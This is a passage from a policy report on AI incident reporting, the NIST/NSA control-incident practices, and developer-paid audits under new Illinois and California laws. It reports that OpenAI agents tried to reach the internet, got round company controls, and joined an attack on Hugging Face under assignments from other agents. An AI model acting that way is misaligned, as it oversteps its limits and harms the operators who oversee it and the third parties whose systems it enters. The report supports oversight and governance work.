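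Australia also ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, but the government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese said developers would have to report incidents, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider" making reports mandatory and setting a time limit for them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

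The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can fine developers and evaluate their models. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic would both welcome a duty to report, and both acknowledged that telling the government is currently voluntary.

If Australia had had the EU's five-day rule for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and if the minor Medicare break-in had counted as serious, the government would have learned of it by about 17 August, 24 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have helped during the previous 54 days, when the developer had not yet found the break-in. A strict reporting duty could even discourage developers from searching old records, since every discovery would start a deadline. This is a good reason to protect developers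 that report promptly, which the Australian review recommended exploring.

### The October practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The US centre helped to write them. ExecutiveGov links the practices to the 2025 AI Action Plan and a NIST workshop in May, so the agencies were already interested in the subject before the attack on Hugging Face.

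According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits its operator has set. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet, which looks like a near-miss. The takeover that staff found on 5 July looks like an incident. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had reported both events promptly, American officials could have known before the attack on Hugging Face that the company's agents were getting round its controls.

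The definition excludes actions that the operator or a hostile outsider directed. This exclusion is hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the agents that took part had received assignments from other agents. Those assignments were not OpenAI's instructions, and it isn't obvious that the agents issuing them were hostile outsiders.

The practices on evidence address several of the problems that METR and Redwood faced. They call for developers to keep the model's weights, records of actions that the controls blocked, and precisely timestamped logs that agents can't alter. They also call for people to verify the key facts and for a model from a different family to check any analysis done by AI.

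Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and meet their legal duties to report. They can then send further details and report near-misses to the US centre and the NSA. However, these near-miss reports are voluntary and would not necessarily reach the Australian government. An article by lawyers in the National Law Review says the practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give companies another reason to follow them.

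### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has had international rules for accident investigation since the 1950s. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. Investigators have a right to the wreckage and the records, including those from crash-resistant recorders. They investigate to prevent accidents, and the courts deal with blame separately. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots can also report near-misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

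By this standard, the investigators at OpenAI lacked access to the research model, which the company had deactivated after the attack, so they could not run it to test their explanations. They were also there by invitation and lacked the authority to decide what the investigation covered. Official investigators of aircraft crashes have that authority, even though they rely on help from the manufacturer, which knows the aircraft best. With the same authority, METR and Redwood could have looked into the missed warnings while still relying on OpenAI's staff for help.

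Australia has yet to decide how to separate safety investigations from punishment. Its review recommended exploring protection for companies that disclose incidents, and considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that fears prosecution will probably have lawyers review every report before submitting it. In aviation, different bodies investigate and punish. Australia could do the same by sending incident reports to its AI Safety Institute and leaving fines to the new regulator. But aviation's leniency towards pilots, who share the danger on board, may not suit developers, who bear little of the harm their agents do to others.

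The comparison with air accident investigation is weakest on how investigators learn that something has happened. An airliner can't crash unnoticed, but an agent can enter a government website and leave without anyone knowing for months. An aircraft recorder also holds a limited amount of data in a standard form, and the aircraft has no motive to falsify it. When investigators find a fault in one aircraft, regulators can ground all aircraft of that type until they are repaired. But an AI developer may have replaced its model before an investigation ends, and nobody yet knows how far a finding about one model applies to the next.

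Investigators of AI incidents therefore depend much more on someone searching developers' logs for events that nobody has reported. Developers now do most of that searching, though outside evaluators working inside the companies could share it.

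## Audits paid for by developers

Listed companies pay accountants to check their books, and regulators and investors rely on the result. Some American politicians want similar checks on AI developers. Developers would pay for the audits and the government would need fewer specialists of its own, but auditors would depend for income on the companies they judge.

### The Illinois law

Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

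The audits start in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies' revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the law covers such developers even if they are based outside Illinois, as long as people in the state can use their models.

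Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework and met the law's other rules on disclosure. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise. If a developer promises to delay any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge, the auditor can check whether it ran the test and kept its promise, but does not have to judge whether 60 per cent was a sensible limit. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it also has a reason to promise little.

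The developer chooses the auditor, which must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The law does not mention testing the model.

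Within 30 days of getting the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The redacted copy leaves out trade secrets and anything that could endanger security, and the developer must describe what it removed and why. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still give them a redacted version. The legislature exempted full reports from freedom of information requests, so it apparently expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps through lawsuits.

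The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, compared with the 3 per cent that the European Commission can impose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, but none appears to have published one.

### California's voluntary system

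California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations can take payment from the companies they assess. Each year they report to the state on their methods and funding, but not on their findings about any model.

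A developer's main incentive to be audited is that an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues the developer over harm from its model. Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. According to a California Senate analysis, the 2025 version would have had private bodies certify that developers were taking enough care, and would have let applicants check their own independence from the industry. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The final law includes neither the certification nor the commission.

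AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer that wanted an outside check on its compliance with SB 53, for example, would have to use one of them. Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. The final law also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during an audit, but it omits an earlier draft's ban on joining the client for a year afterward.

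Registered auditors must list any gaps in their evidence or access, as Casper and colleagues wanted all assessors of AI models to do. But the auditors give their report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state.

### The Accord and the evaluators at Anthropic

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for an outside auditor. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's controls are working as intended. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments involves giving the government a copy of the auditor's report.

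Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the Accord creates no new legal requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no common auditor or single testing method, so each company has to find its own. No signatory appears to have published an audit under the Accord by early December.

Anthropic has made more progress with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Amodei promised them on 12 September, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data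 and some details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Only METR has this much freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and that evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a team by early December.

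Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law requires it to let the team stay. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

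### Four parts of independence

An assessor can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. UK AISI takes no money from developers but relies on them for access. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI chose the period METR could examine. The table separates four common meanings of independence.

| | Money | Access | Choice of question | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
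| Illinois auditor | Developer pays, whatever the result | Legal right to necessary materials | Law sets the subjects, developer sets the limits | Developer publishes a redacted report |
| California registered auditor | Client can pay | Whatever the client allows | Auditor and client agree the scope | Client gets the report |
| Auditor under the Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Whether the company's controls work | Board committee gets the report |
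| METR at Anthropic | No financial dependence, according to Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes, with limited redactions |

Money can influence an auditor even when the fee is fixed. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and normally has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the contract each year. Its expected future profit, in millions of dollars, is:

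0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

If a critical report cuts the chance of keeping next year's contract to 50 per cent and has no effect after that, the figure falls to 0.5 × (1 + 9), or $5 million. An honest critical report then costs the auditor $4 million, even though the developer paid this year's fee in full. The Illinois rule against conditional payment does not prevent this loss, because the developer can hire someone else next year.

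The choice of question matters because even an honest auditor with complete access can be asked the wrong one. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework, even if the framework left out the real danger. METR's terms are better on this point because METR can write about Anthropic's risks in general.

Freedom to publish makes the other three easier to check. If an assessor can tell the public that a company withheld records or narrowed the question, the company has a reason not to do either. Illinois requires the developer to explain its redactions but doesn't give the auditor a right to dispute them publicly.

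### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, the most polluting plants there had been required to hire outside auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

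They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant
- independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

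Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented or adjusted them. A clean report was almost worthless as evidence that a plant was within the limit. Even if every plant within the limit got a clean report, only 44 per cent of the plants with clean reports (41 of every 93) were within it, compared with 41 per cent of all plants.

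Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also made fewer false reports under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of this size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most likely to face serious penalties. More honest reports therefore reduced pollution, at least where a regulator was ready to act on them.

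The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also covered only factory pollution in one state, where cheating was already common. Large accounting firms with reputations to protect might behave better than Gujarat's auditors did. But the experiment shows that legally requiring companies to hire outside auditors can produce thousands of measurements from which the government learns very little.

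### What the AI laws leave out

Neither state has adopted random assignment, a central pool or routine repeat checks. The Illinois ban on conditional fees resembles Gujarat's fixed fee, but Gujarat's auditors also knew that the plants they audited could not replace them. AB 1405 makes auditors keep the documents behind their results for ten years, which would help anyone who wanted to repeat an audit, but it does not require the state to repeat any.

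Some parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy for AI. Engineers can measure the smoke from a chimney twice in a month and compare both readings with a legal limit. An AI developer may have changed its model by the time a second team arrives, and there is no agreed limit. Developers would also object to giving their secrets to an auditor chosen by lottery. But the state could choose auditors at random from a list of those with good security, and a second team could check documents and test records even after the developer had replaced the model.

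Illinois already requires each large developer to pay the state its share of the cost of administering the law. If the law were amended, the state could collect audit fees in the same way, put them in a central pool, and choose the auditors itself.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist. British officials found only a small market when they bought evaluations, which supports this argument. A rule against financial ties could also exclude some of the few people who are qualified. Demand may grow quickly, as Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the Illinois computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

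However, the number of developers matters more than the number of models, because Illinois requires one audit a year for each large developer. A handful of good teams could probably audit them all, and the start date gives those teams time to hire. Checking whether a company kept its promises also takes less rare expertise than testing whether its model can build a weapon. Focusing on promises makes the law easier to carry out, but the audits will reveal less about how dangerous the models are.

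The lack of a standard is a harder problem. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI evaluators, unlike accountants, have none. A California Chamber of Commerce representative told legislators that a register of auditors without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill. He said that businesses could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

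California's agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies in the Accord have also agreed to meet to set standards. If developers write the standard alone, they may choose one they already satisfy. Before a common standard exists, an auditor can check whether a developer has kept its own promises, but it can't tell the government whether one developer is safer than another.

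### False reassurance and cost

A developer could advertise a clean audit as proof that its model is safe, even if the auditor found only that the company followed its own rules. The Gujarat results suggest that audits could mislead officials even about whether the company followed those rules. If officials inspect less because they trust the audits, the law could leave them worse informed than before. California will require auditors to describe the limits of each audit in their report to the client. This could reduce the risk if the client publishes that part, but it won't help if the auditor is hiding a problem.

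The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that audits are costly and that the field is still developing, according to another California Assembly analysis. For the developers that Illinois covers, even a $5 million audit would cost at most 1 per cent of their annual revenue. Cost is a stronger objection to extending the duty to small companies, or to making one developer pay for similar audits in several states. Illinois partly addresses this duplication by letting a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, if one is passed.

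Governments also have to pay for supervision. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. That is about as much as Congress gives the US centre for its own testing of models, so the register needs to improve the audits considerably to be worth the money.

### Checking the auditors

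Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The usual answer is accreditation, in which a separate body checks an assessor's competence and can withdraw its approval. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain if governments required them. California's register is much weaker than accreditation, because auditors describe their own methods and qualifications and don't have to pass an examination. Designation under SB 813 is closer to accreditation, since the agency will judge applicants' expertise and can suspend them for conflicts of interest or poor security.

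Withdrawing approval deters dishonesty only if somebody is likely to discover it. Suppose the state repeats one audit in five, always finds any hidden problem and withdraws the auditor's approval. If the auditor in the earlier example hid a problem, it would have a one-in-five chance of losing $9 million in future profit, an expected loss of $1.8 million. That is less than the $4 million that honesty would cost it. An auditor with five such clients would risk $45 million, an expected loss of $9 million, so it would do better to be honest. Accreditation and repeat checks therefore work best together, and on auditors with several clients.

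Researchers the developer has not hired could provide another check, but they often need an account with the company, which can close the account or threaten to sue them for trying to bypass its safeguards. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers promise not to punish people who test their products in good faith. Neither Illinois nor California has given outside researchers this protection. Providing it would cost the state almost nothing, though the researchers would still have access only to the public product.

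Governments can remove the financial conflict by paying assessors themselves. Britain does this with UK AISI, and Liu's proposal for classified testing in the United States would use research centres that the Defense Department already funds. Taxpayers bear the cost unless the state recovers it from developers through a levy. Assessors also still need a legal right of access. Amodei has asked Congress to place evaluators inside the companies, and a law doing so could provide that right if it also stopped developers from choosing the evaluators.
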